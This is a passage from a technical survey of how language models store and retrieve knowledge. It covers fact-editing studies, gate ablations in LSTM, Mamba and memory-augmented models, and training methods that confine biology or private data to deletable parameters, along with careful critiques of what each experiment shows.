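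These reversals suggest that an edit often overrides an old fact without erasing it. Sometimes the old answer comes back while the edit is still in place. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a Llama 3 model edited to name a new US president. The model gave the new name when given a plain prompt but returned to its original answer when the prompt also included "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

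A successful edit reveals little about location, and the clearest example is an experiment by Wang and Veitch (2025) in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edits to make the model Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. Editing 16 attention heads chosen at random often worked as well as editing 16 heads chosen by a probe, and about as well as training all the layers' attention outputs. Of 24 single heads tried at random, 5 were enough on their own. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a stored fact, but the result agrees with what Hase and colleagues found when they compared tracing with fact editing.

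Locating the original fact would require a different experiment on the unedited model. A researcher could remove the trained entries that the model reads for Darrieux's name and check whether it still answers "French", then remove equally large entries read elsewhere in the same prompt as a control. If the model still answered "French", the backbone could supply the fact without those entries. If it didn't, the entries might hold the fact, or they might only help later layers recognize her name, and suppressing DeepSeek's table leaves the same ambiguity.

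### One fact under many addresses

EngramEdit needs several phrasings because which entries the model reads depends on the prompt's wording. If a name has four or more tokens, all three sequences ending at its last token lie inside the name, so the model reads the same entries for every phrasing. If the name is a single token, such as "Alex", the sequences include the words before it. The model reads entries for "of Alex" and "employer of Alex" when the prompt is "The employer of Alex", but different ones when it is "The company that employs Alex". Cai and colleagues therefore told the model to vary the words just before the name.

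Generalization on CounterFact was 75.0% with the original prompt alone. It rose to 95.2% with two extra phrasings and 97.0% with four, but eight brought no further gain. Efficacy stayed at about 99% throughout. Plain fine-tuning of the table entries benefited more from the same four phrasings, with generalization rising from 59.1% to 90.7%. Much of the improvement with both methods therefore came from covering more addresses.

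Li's examples show how literal the lookup is. A doctor's name written under "My doctor's name is Dr." also came out after "My GP is Dr.", which ends in the same two words, but not after "Who is my doctor? Dr." A favourite spice written under "My favorite spice is" dropped to 1,400th place among the model's predictions after "I love the spice". The model answered half of 20 prompts about four facts correctly when each fact was written under one phrasing, and all 20 when each was written under all five phrasings.

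Some of Cai and colleagues' paraphrases also acted as an accidental read block. Of the 4,000 unseen paraphrases, 78 contained none of the sequences updated for their fact, so the updates were in place but the model did not retrieve them. Based on the published totals, about 70 of these failed and about 10% succeeded, which is close to the 10.6% that kept the new answer when the updates were switched off. In this small and unrandomized sample, updates the model could not reach had no more effect than updates that were switched off, as expected from the simple memory described at the start.

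Before editing, the model preferred the old answer on about 89% of the same paraphrases. Training may have written each original fact under many addresses, because the training text expressed it in many ways, or the backbone may hold one version that any wording can reach. The need for several phrasings does not show how the model stores its original facts. Narrow recall also occurs when the text does not fix the address. MoEEdit, which changes experts chosen by a router, reached only 67.1% on paraphrases, and this fell to 59.8% when it received the same extra phrasings.

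Multi-step questions pose another problem because the text may never name the second subject. One case in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions about edited facts, makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. A question about the head of state of Santos's country does not contain "United Kingdom", so the model can retrieve the second update only if it first writes those words itself.

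Cai and colleagues tested 3,000 such cases, once with the model answering directly and once with it writing out its reasoning first. A case counted as correct if the model correctly answered at least one wording of its question.

| Steps | EngramEdit, direct | EngramEdit, with reasoning | Best other method, with reasoning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 9.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 20.1% | 4.6% |
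| 4 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |

Li found a similar dependence on wording with 63 pairs of facts, such as who a user's doctor is and where that doctor works. The model recalled the individual facts 99% of the time. It answered questions that required both facts 91% of the time when the question happened to end in the words of the second stored fact, and 13% of the time otherwise.

In Niu's small models, by contrast, an internal vector selects the expert, so the intermediate answer doesn't have to appear in the text. Most edits to these models carried over to two-step questions. But addressing by text cannot be the only obstacle on MQuAKE, because ordinary fine-tuning of the experts doesn't depend on a text address and still scored at most 8% at any number of steps when the model answered directly.

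## Recurrent models: removing the write, read and forget gates

A recurrent model's memory starts empty with each text, unlike a lookup table, so a researcher can block a write in a trained model without changing its weights. This memory mostly holds information about the text itself, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural.

### Two units for grammatical number

The best-known recurrent design before transformers was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. Each unit has a cell that holds one number, C, and sends an output, h, to the rest of the network:

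C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · C̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(C_t)

The index t is the position of the current word, C̃ is the new candidate for storage, and tanh squeezes any number to between –1 and 1. The input gate i is a write gate, and the output gate o is a read gate. The forget gate f is misleadingly named, because a value of 1 keeps the old content and a value of 0 clears it. The network computes all three gates from the current word and the previous outputs of its units.

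Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set the output of each of a model's 1,300 units to zero in turn. Many test sentences had a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy near the cars greets". The model was right if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so guessing would score 50%. Two units stood out. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

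| Start of sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy, or the boys | 100.0 | – | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. The gates of both units behave as one would design them by hand. In unit 988, the input gate opens at a singular subject while the forget gate clears the old content. The input gate then stays nearly shut and the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, and the output gate opens just before the verb.

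Suppose an empty cell stores –0.9 at "boy". If the input gate then stays at 0 and the forget gate at 1, the cell still holds –0.9 after "cars". If the input gate were instead 0.5 at "cars" and the candidate were 0.9, the cell would hold –0.45.

Removing a unit does not show whether it is needed for storing or for retrieving, because its output would also be zero if either its input or output gate stayed shut throughout. The evidence about each gate comes from recordings. Closing the input gate only at "boy", or the output gate only before the verb, would have tested each role directly.

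The model also keeps a second, less durable record of the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to recover this number from all units except 776 and 988. The classifier was correct for several words after the subject but failed once a noun of the opposite number appeared. Ten units tracked the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on easy sentences more than removing random groups of the same size. This second record explains why removing unit 776 or 988 alone did little harm when the verb came soon after the subject.

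Another unit, 1150, seems to control when the two number units write. It becomes more active between subject and verb, then drops sharply. Its connections to the number units are 7 to 16 standard deviations from the average connection, and they push those units' forget gates towards 1 and input gates towards 0. Yet its output does not favour singular or plural verbs. Removing a group of such syntax units lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun. Damage to units that control access can make a model lose information that those units do not hold, as with the router in Niu's model. However, when Lakretz and colleagues removed units one at a time, only removing 776 or 988 consistently brought accuracy on the hardest sentences down to about chance. The group result therefore does not show how much unit 1150 contributed.

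### Blocking one token's write in Mamba

Mamba is a later recurrent design that performs comparably to transformers of similar size. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied the main transformer experiments to its 2.8-billion-parameter version. The facts studied come from training, so they must be in the weights. The recurrent memory carries information about each fact's subject from one token to later ones.

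Each Mamba layer has three weight matrices that matter here. W_a prepares a token's vector for the memory, which combines it with earlier tokens and returns a vector s. W_g computes a gate g from the same token. The layer multiplies s by g, entry by entry, and W_o maps the product to a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. W_a is therefore on the write path, while g works like a read gate.

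The tracing experiment replaced the subject of the prompt instead of adding noise to it. For example, "Michael Jordan professionally played" became a prompt about Pelé. The researchers then restored one vector from the original run. Across 400 facts, restoring a vector had strong effects at the same two places as in GPT models: the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers.

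They then restored a vector while holding s, g or the layer's whole output at its value from the Pelé run. At the end of the subject, before about layer 27, all three blocks weakened the recovery, with the whole output having the largest effect, then g, then s. Part of this order follows from the architecture, because blocking the output also blocks everything s and g contribute. At the end of the prompt, blocking either s or the whole output in layers 47 to 50 greatly reduced the recovery, which suggests that the model retrieves information from earlier tokens there.

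In a transformer, Geva and colleagues could stop the last token from attending to the subject and leave all other links open. Sharma and colleagues found this hard to reproduce in Mamba, because the memory mixes tokens before a later token reads them. Instead, they blocked a chosen token's write in a window of ten layers by replacing the vector entering the memory with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This prevents the token's own information from reaching any later token through those layers' memories.

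The experiment used 700 facts and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. Blocking the words that state the relation lowered this probability by up to 50%, with the largest effect in early to middle layers. The effect of blocking the subject peaked twice. The first peak, in early layers, probably reflects the model combining the parts of a name. The second, in layers 43 to 48, suggests that information about the subject moves to later tokens there. Information about the relation thus seems to move before information about the subject, as it did in GPT models.

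The block is less precise than described. It affects every token between the subject and the answer, so Sharma and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about the last token. It also changes what the memory returns at the blocked token. Because Mamba computes its update rule from each input, replacing that input can also change how much older content remains in memory.

Editing did little to distinguish the paths. Using ROME on 2,000 CounterFact statements, the researchers could insert facts by editing W_a, W_g or W_o in a range of early and middle layers. Edits to W_o worked best, edits to W_g failed abruptly at some middle layers, and edits to W_a in early layers carried over poorly to paraphrases. As in transformers, a successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the old fact was stored.

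### Training without a gate

Instead of blocking a gate in a finished model, a researcher can remove it before training. Farhan and Chaudhary (2026), in *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?*, did this with a small GPT-2 model that reasons without writing out words. On each pass, the model feeds its last internal vector, h, back in as the next input. This method, called CoCoNuT, has no separate memory, so they added a memory vector c with three gates:

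h′ = (1 − f) · h + r · c

c ← LayerNorm(c + w · h′)

The read gate r brings the old memory into the current vector, and the write gate w adds the result to the memory. LayerNorm rescales the new memory, and h′ becomes the next input. The forget gate f shrinks the current vector h and, unlike an LSTM's forget gate, does not act on the memory.

For each ablation, they fixed one gate at zero throughout training. They tested the models on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

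| Version | Exact match | Correct answers | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All gates | 14.0 | 70 | 19.4 |
| Writing frozen after the second pass | 13.2 | 66 | – |
| CoCoNuT, no memory | 10.4 | 52 | 15.2 |
| No read gate | 9.4 | 47 | 17.8 |
| No write gate | 8.8 | 44 | 17.1 |
| No forget gate | 8.4 | 42 | 18.9 |

Farhan and Chaudhary call the write gate the "most structurally critical" because nothing enters the memory without it. Their results do not set it apart from the other gates. Removing the forget gate lowered exact match more, as they also point out, although that model had the highest F1 of the three reduced models. All three scored below the baseline in exact match and above it in F1, so whether the memory appears to help or hurt depends on the measure.

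The formulas explain why the write and read results are so close. The memory starts at zero. Without a write gate it stays at zero, and without a read gate its contents never reach h′. In both cases the first equation becomes h′ = (1 − f) · h, so the two versions are the same model unless LayerNorm adds a learned constant, which the model without a write gate could still read. If LayerNorm adds no such constant, the gap of three questions between them must come from chance differences in training.

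With 500 questions and accuracy near 10%, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and each version was trained only once. The ranking of the three gates is therefore uncertain. Even the full model's 3.6-point lead over the baseline is less than two standard errors of the difference.

Removing a gate during training tests something different from masking it afterwards, because a model trained without the gate can learn other ways to answer. Masking the finished 14.0% model would show how much that model relies on its memory. The loss could be much larger, as it was when Niu suppressed the memory of a trained model.

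When the write gate was frozen after the second of six passes, the model answered only four fewer questions correctly. Farhan and Chaudhary conclude that the model stores the necessary information early and then keeps reading it. That is plausible, but a single run cannot rule out a larger drop. They also found that the memory vector resembled the vector for "Penn" when the model correctly named William Penn as a township's founder. This suggests that the name was in the memory, but not that the answer depended on it.

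### A skipped token cannot be read later

In a memory that never erases, the content is the sum of w_s · v_s k_sᵀ over every past token s. If the write gate w_s was zero for one token, its value v_s is missing from the sum, and no query can retrieve it. Closing the read gate at one moment leaves the stored content in place, so later reads can still retrieve it.

This one-way dependence can make a write block look more damaging than a read block on the same memory. If a researcher blocks one write and one read, the write block affects every later use of the token, while the read block affects only one. Blocking both gates throughout the text removes this difference.

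In *Write What Matters*, Chen and Cheng (2026) state the same limit for a memory with several slots: if the model skips a token, no reading rule can recover it. The limit applies to each memory separately. Their model has two layers with four heads each, so one head may store what another skips.

They compared three write policies in small models trained on artificial sequences. One policy wrote every token to four slots. The second used a learned gate to decide whether to write each token. The third, an oracle, was given labels identifying the facts and wrote only the facts. At the end of each sequence, the model had to recall the values of 16 keys. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on sequences longer than those in training, where guessing would score about 0.016.

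| Task | Write everything | Learned gate | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every context token is a fact | 0.472 | 0.337 | 0.336 |
| One context token in four is a fact | 0.048 | 0.222 | 0.372 |

Selective writing helped greatly when most tokens were irrelevant, since useless writes interfere with useful ones. It hurt when every token was a fact, probably because the learned gate allowed only 40% of possible writes and blocked facts that the model needed later.

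The oracle's result makes that explanation doubtful. On the first task, the oracle wrote every fact and skipped only the queries, yet it did no better than the learned gate. Chen and Cheng warn that their model updates its memory before reading it, so writing a query can change the answer to that query. Some of the learned gate's loss may therefore come from skipping queries rather than facts. But in versions that varied the number of slots per token, the oracle did slightly better than writing everything (0.422 against 0.398), so skipping queries does not always hurt.

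### A write gate that never closes

Removing a write gate can mean fixing it at 0, which stops all writing, or at 1, which writes everything at full strength. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, tested the second kind in KronLSTM, a language model with a matrix memory S and separate gates for forgetting, erasing and writing. Its update is

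S ← SF − β(vᵀSFk)vkᵀ + c·vkᵀ

F holds the forget gates, β is the erase gate, and c is the write gate. The term in brackets measures how strongly the memory already links the key k to the value v. The erase step reduces only that link, so it does less harm to other values stored under similar keys.

If k and v have length 1 and nothing is forgotten, each repetition of a pair changes the strength of its link from x to (1 − β)x + c, where β is the erase gate and c is the write gate. If the gates are constant, the strength approaches c/β. When both gates are 0.2, the final strength is 1, but fixing the write gate at 1 raises it to 5. Repeated material could then mask a fact that appears once.

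Hartl and colleagues trained four versions with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The language score below averages six tests of common sense and word prediction. The recall tests use texts of about 2,000 tokens, and the needle tests ask for details hidden in longer texts. All scores are percentages.

| Version | Language | Recall | Needle, 4,000 tokens | Needle, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
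| Full model | 59.7 | 30.3 | 59.5 | 14.3 |
| Write gate fixed at 1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 41.9 | 10.1 |
| Erase gate also scales writing | 60.0 | 30.8 | 46.9 | 11.8 |
| Values not rescaled to length 1 | 59.4 | 31.3 | 39.6 | 12.6 |

Replacing the learned write gate with a fixed one lowered scores by 17.6 points on the 4,000-token needle test but by only 1.5 on the language tests. A learned write gate can therefore matter much more for finding a detail in a long text than for ordinary prediction. Scores on the shorter recall tests barely changed, so the gate does not help with all retrieval.

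The last row is a control. Keeping the write gate but not rescaling the values lowered the 4,000-token score even further, to 39.6. That test seems sensitive to several changes in how the memory is updated, so the large drop is not specific to removing the write gate.

### Learning to read from a fixed write

During training, writing also depends on reading, because a model can learn what to write only if an error at a later read changes the earlier write. Ordinary training does this by sending the error signal back through the text. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) studies models that learn from each input as it arrives and keep no past inputs. Their error signal reaches only the latest step, so it can correct how the model reads its current memory but not how it wrote an old item.

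The model's write path is fixed. Random, frozen matrices turn the current input, the previous input and a clock signal into a key, and another pair of frozen matrices turns the two inputs into a value. Training adjusts the query and how fast the memory's contents fade. The model can then look up an item by what came before it or by when it appeared.

To test the choice, Elsayed and colleagues trained versions in which the key weights, the value weights or both could change. Each model had to output the first symbol after receiving eight. The version with frozen writing was the most accurate and remained so as the number of possible symbols grew to 512.

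Measurements of the error signal support their explanation. They compared the part of the signal that reaches the latest step with the part that this kind of training discards. The two parts were nearly unrelated for the write weights, and sometimes pointed in opposite directions, but they rarely conflicted for the weights that control fading.

The complete design also did well against other recurrent models. In a maze task, a model saw pairs of symbols and directions, waited, and then had to turn in the direction paired with one of the symbols. With eight pairs, the complete design succeeded more than 99% of the time, compared with 63% for the alternative. The two models have different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing.

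The frozen weights performed best, but under a training method that cannot properly train the model to write. Training the same versions with the full error signal, which is easy for sequences of nine steps, would show whether learned writing is inherently worse or only harder to learn with the original method. However, a model with fixed writing cannot learn what to erase, and stored items interfere with each other more as their number grows.

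The same model clearly shows that a memory can contain information the network does not use. Elsayed and colleagues fitted linear probes to the memory before training the model and could recover, for example, which symbol had followed another. The random write path had already stored this information, but the network had not yet learned to retrieve it.

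## Choosing where training writes, then deleting that part

Training writes information into a model by updating its weights. Researchers can restrict which weights a text changes, delete those weights after training and test what the model still knows. They choose the weights to delete before training, whereas the researchers who switched off DeepSeek's lookup table had let training fill it freely. Most of this work aims to remove hazardous or private information, but it also tests whether knowledge stays where training put it.

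### One masked update

A parameter's gradient measures how fast the model's error on a text changes as that parameter increases. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, control these steps with a method called Selective Gradient Masking:

1. Before training, they designate a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer as removable. The other parameters are the retained ones.
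2. When a label assigns a text to the target subject, the whole model processes it and computes every gradient. The method then sets the gradients of the retained parameters to zero, so the text changes only the removable ones.
3. For some texts with a confident label for another subject, the method switches the removable parameters off while the model processes the text. The retained parameters therefore learn to work alone.
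4. All remaining texts train the whole model as usual.
5. After training, the researchers set the removable parameters to zero.

Suppose a model outputs r + f, where r is a retained parameter that starts at 1 and f is a removable parameter that starts at 0. The correct output for a target text is 3. If the error is ½(3 − r − f)², both gradients are –2, and an ordinary gradient step of size 0.5 raises r to 2 and f to 1. The output is now 3, but deleting f would only lower it to 2, so half of the change from training on the text would remain in r.

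If we mask the gradient of r, r stays at 1 and f rises to 1. Deleting f then returns the output to 1, as if the model had never seen the text. The mask also slows learning, so the output after this step is only 2.

### Masking activations instead

In the earlier version of the method, *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) masked the gradients of activations, the numbers a model computes for a particular text. Training computes gradients by sending an error signal backwards from the output through the layers. A mask on an activation stops the signal at that point.

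Blocking gradients at activations also distorts the updates of removable parameters in earlier layers, because those parameters receive part of their gradient through the blocked activations. Selective Gradient Masking avoids this by backpropagating the full gradient and then discarding the unwanted parameter gradients.

An activation mask also protects only part of a retained neuron from updates. Masking the gradient of the neuron's coefficient stops updates to its key. But the gradient of its value is the coefficient multiplied by the signal from the layer's output, and the mask changes neither, so training on a target text can still change the value. Cloud and colleagues also masked only some layers, which left the others unprotected.

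Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They directed updates for 20 biology terms to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. At first, the deletion damaged the whole model. Loss, the error that training minimizes, rose by 1.69 on texts about the target subject and by 1.94 on ordinary web text.

They then retrained the model for 32 steps on web text and tried to restore the target subject with two example texts. Loss on target texts remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. When they left the 20 terms out of the calculation, the increase was still 0.17, so the neurons had affected more than the labelled words.

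Cloud and colleagues describe an effect they call absorption. Once some neurons handle part of a subject, they also reduce the error on related unlabeled texts, which leaves less for other neurons to learn.

### Other neurons learn to rely on the removable ones

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found a problem with controlling updates alone. They divided the feed-forward neurons into two groups. Texts that appeared repeatedly in training updated one group, and all other texts updated the other. Deleting the first group should have removed only what the repeated texts had taught, but it also made the model worse at predicting new text, and the damage grew as training continued.

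The example with r and f shows how this can happen. After the masked step, r and f are both 1. Suppose the correct output for a text on another subject is 1, and training on that text may update only r. If f stays on, the output is 2, the gradient of r is 1, and the next step lowers r to 0.5. Deleting f then leaves an output of 0.5, although the model correctly output 1 for this text before it learned anything about the target. If f is switched off during the step, r stays at 1.

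The masks had restricted where training on the repeated texts stored information, but the rest of the network had learned to use that information. Step 3 of Selective Gradient Masking addresses this by restricting reading as well.

Ghosal and colleagues instead gave each repeated text its own set of neurons, which stay off for other texts, but let it update the shared neurons too. They tested this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Deleting each text's own neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. The shared neurons still held some of the memorized text.

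### Missing labels and leakage

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons were removable. The researchers left varying shares of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a faulty classifier.

The natural alternative is filtering, which discards the labelled target texts and trains on the rest. Whenever the labels missed some Spanish, the masked model forgot Spanish more thoroughly than the filtered one but was slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

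The researchers also measured leakage, which is how much the retained parameters learn from unlabelled target texts. When 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for filtering. In this model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

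These leakage figures may be too low. A model can give Spanish words extremely small probabilities after deletion, which raises the loss even if some knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results by training one adjustment per vocabulary token, but not when measuring leakage. Any general damage to the model would also make leakage look smaller.

To test absorption, the researchers measured the gradients that stories would produce without any masks. Relative to parameter size, Spanish stories produced much larger updates in the removable parameters than in the retained ones. But the retained parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size cannot fully explain why so little Spanish leaked. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

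### Biology in Wikipedia

The second experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The target for removal was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers used labels from Wikipedia's own classifier and added no labeling errors, though an article labeled as medicine may also contain biology. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

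The table gives each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of its training computation. A negative penalty means the model had a lower loss than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | –10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | –15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

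Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter. The filters did better on general subjects because they replaced the discarded articles with more general text. The earlier activation masks were much less efficient. After full training, their losses were similar to the weak filter's after 20% of training.

The biology penalty was already 85% before deletion, so the 99% does not measure what the deletion removed. One attention head and 64 neurons per layer had evidently learned little biology. A looser version had 256 removable neurons per layer and also let biology texts update the token vectors and the value matrices of the feed-forward layers. Its penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. This is better evidence that the removable parameters had become important for biology, even though biology texts could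 also update parameters that were not removed.

### Recovery by retraining

A high loss may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model can no longer retrieve it. To distinguish the two, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched an ordinary model's.

The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps, and the weakly filtered model needed 325. A model treated with RMU needed only 50. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal vectors for target texts towards a random direction.

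Some of the masked model's resistance may have come from its weaker general ability. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early, at a similar general loss, it took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests the deletion only disrupted access to some of the knowledge.

### Separate modules in larger models

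In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave every feed-forward layer a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on a text about one of these subjects always activates and updates that subject's module. It updates the shared parameters only in some batches, half of them for the 800-million-parameter model. In some general batches, a random module is also active, so that the model learns to perform well with or without it.

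In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting modules gave results close to those of filtering the training data. Raising a module's output from zero to full strength gradually restored its subject without changing general performance. Confining a subject to its module therefore did not require keeping every update from that subject's data out of the shared parameters.

The result depended on the labels. When half of the training data had no labels, after deletion the model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training computation. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Some of the 60% is probably general language ability, which helps with any subject. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtering to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

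### New facts in a trained model

Training can also confine new facts to chosen weights in an existing model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) continued training 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The models memorized many of the details, and their general test scores barely changed.

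Because the researchers knew where training had written the details, they could check whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. They scored each method on how well its changes separated the weights assigned to the targeted details from all other weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the answers well. As with fact editing, a method can control the model's answer by changing weights other than those where the detail was written.

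A method that could change only the right weights scored 0.915, largely because of that restriction, so the retraining test is more informative. After further training on other people's details, fewer email addresses became recoverable again with this method than with the others. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted recovery equally well.

### Moving knowledge a model already has

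Existing knowledge is harder to confine because training has spread it through the model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move such knowledge into removable experts with a method called REX. They tested it on the trained models Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

REX adds eight experts to each layer that has experts. Each is a copy of an original expert that the router selects much more often for target texts than for general ones, and REX weakens that original. During further training, target texts update only the new experts and the router, and general texts update only the original experts and the router. Attention and the other shared parameters stay fixed.

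These update masks prevent training on target texts from changing the original experts, but they do not remove knowledge those experts already hold. REX therefore adds two mechanisms. The first excludes the new experts on general texts before the router chooses, so the original experts must handle these texts alone. Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade because nothing in this training reinforces it. The second penalizes the router when it gives the new experts too little weight on target texts or ranks them too highly on general ones.

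The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, in percent. Intern-S2 originally scored 83.4, and guessing would give 25.

| Version of the method | New experts present | New experts deleted | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Update masks only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |
| With exclusion on general texts | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| With router penalties | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
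| With both | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |

All four versions leave much of the knowledge in the retained parameters. The full method leaves the least, but deletion lowers the score by about the same amount in each version. The full method ends lower because its score had already fallen before the new experts were deleted. The added mechanisms therefore seem to have weakened the old knowledge without moving more of it into the removable experts. Jin and colleagues ran each version with one random seed, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

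As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from each layer. The biology score stayed at 78.9% on average, which shows that the new experts matter more than random ones. But the random experts were probably much less active on the target texts, as in Niu's wrong-expert control.

### What deletion left behind

After the deletion, Jin and colleagues applied RMU to the feed-forward parts of three early layers as a clean-up. The next table gives biology scores for all three models.

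| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Deleted, then cleaned | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cleaned, new experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Cleaned, then fine-tuned without them | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

The clean-up removed 30.5 to 36.6 points that deletion alone had left. Overall scores on a general exam were 4 to 6 points lower than the original models'. Biology and health questions make up 15% of that exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, so the method also removed harmless knowledge close to the target.

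Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score by 48.4 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that these experts store the target knowledge. But before the clean-up, the model scored 62.9% without them, and the clean-up changed only three early layers. Part of the gain may come from the new experts routing target texts around the parameters damaged by the clean-up, which would let later layers use knowledge they still hold. Putting the new experts back only in the cleaned layers would test this.

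Fine-tuning results support the suspicion that the clean-up hid much of the knowledge. Jin and colleagues trained the cleaned models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to the scores they had after deletion alone, so only the effect of deletion lasted. Gemma 4 kept part of the clean-up's effect. When the researchers cleaned the original models without moving or deleting anything, fine-tuning brought the scores back to between 71.5% and 81.0%.

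Putting the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleting them afterwards reduced recovery. Qwen3.5 ended at 42.8% instead of 63.0%, probably because the router sent related material to the new experts, so deleting them removed many of the updates. A developer can use this procedure before releasing a model, but someone who fine-tunes the released version does not have the removable experts.
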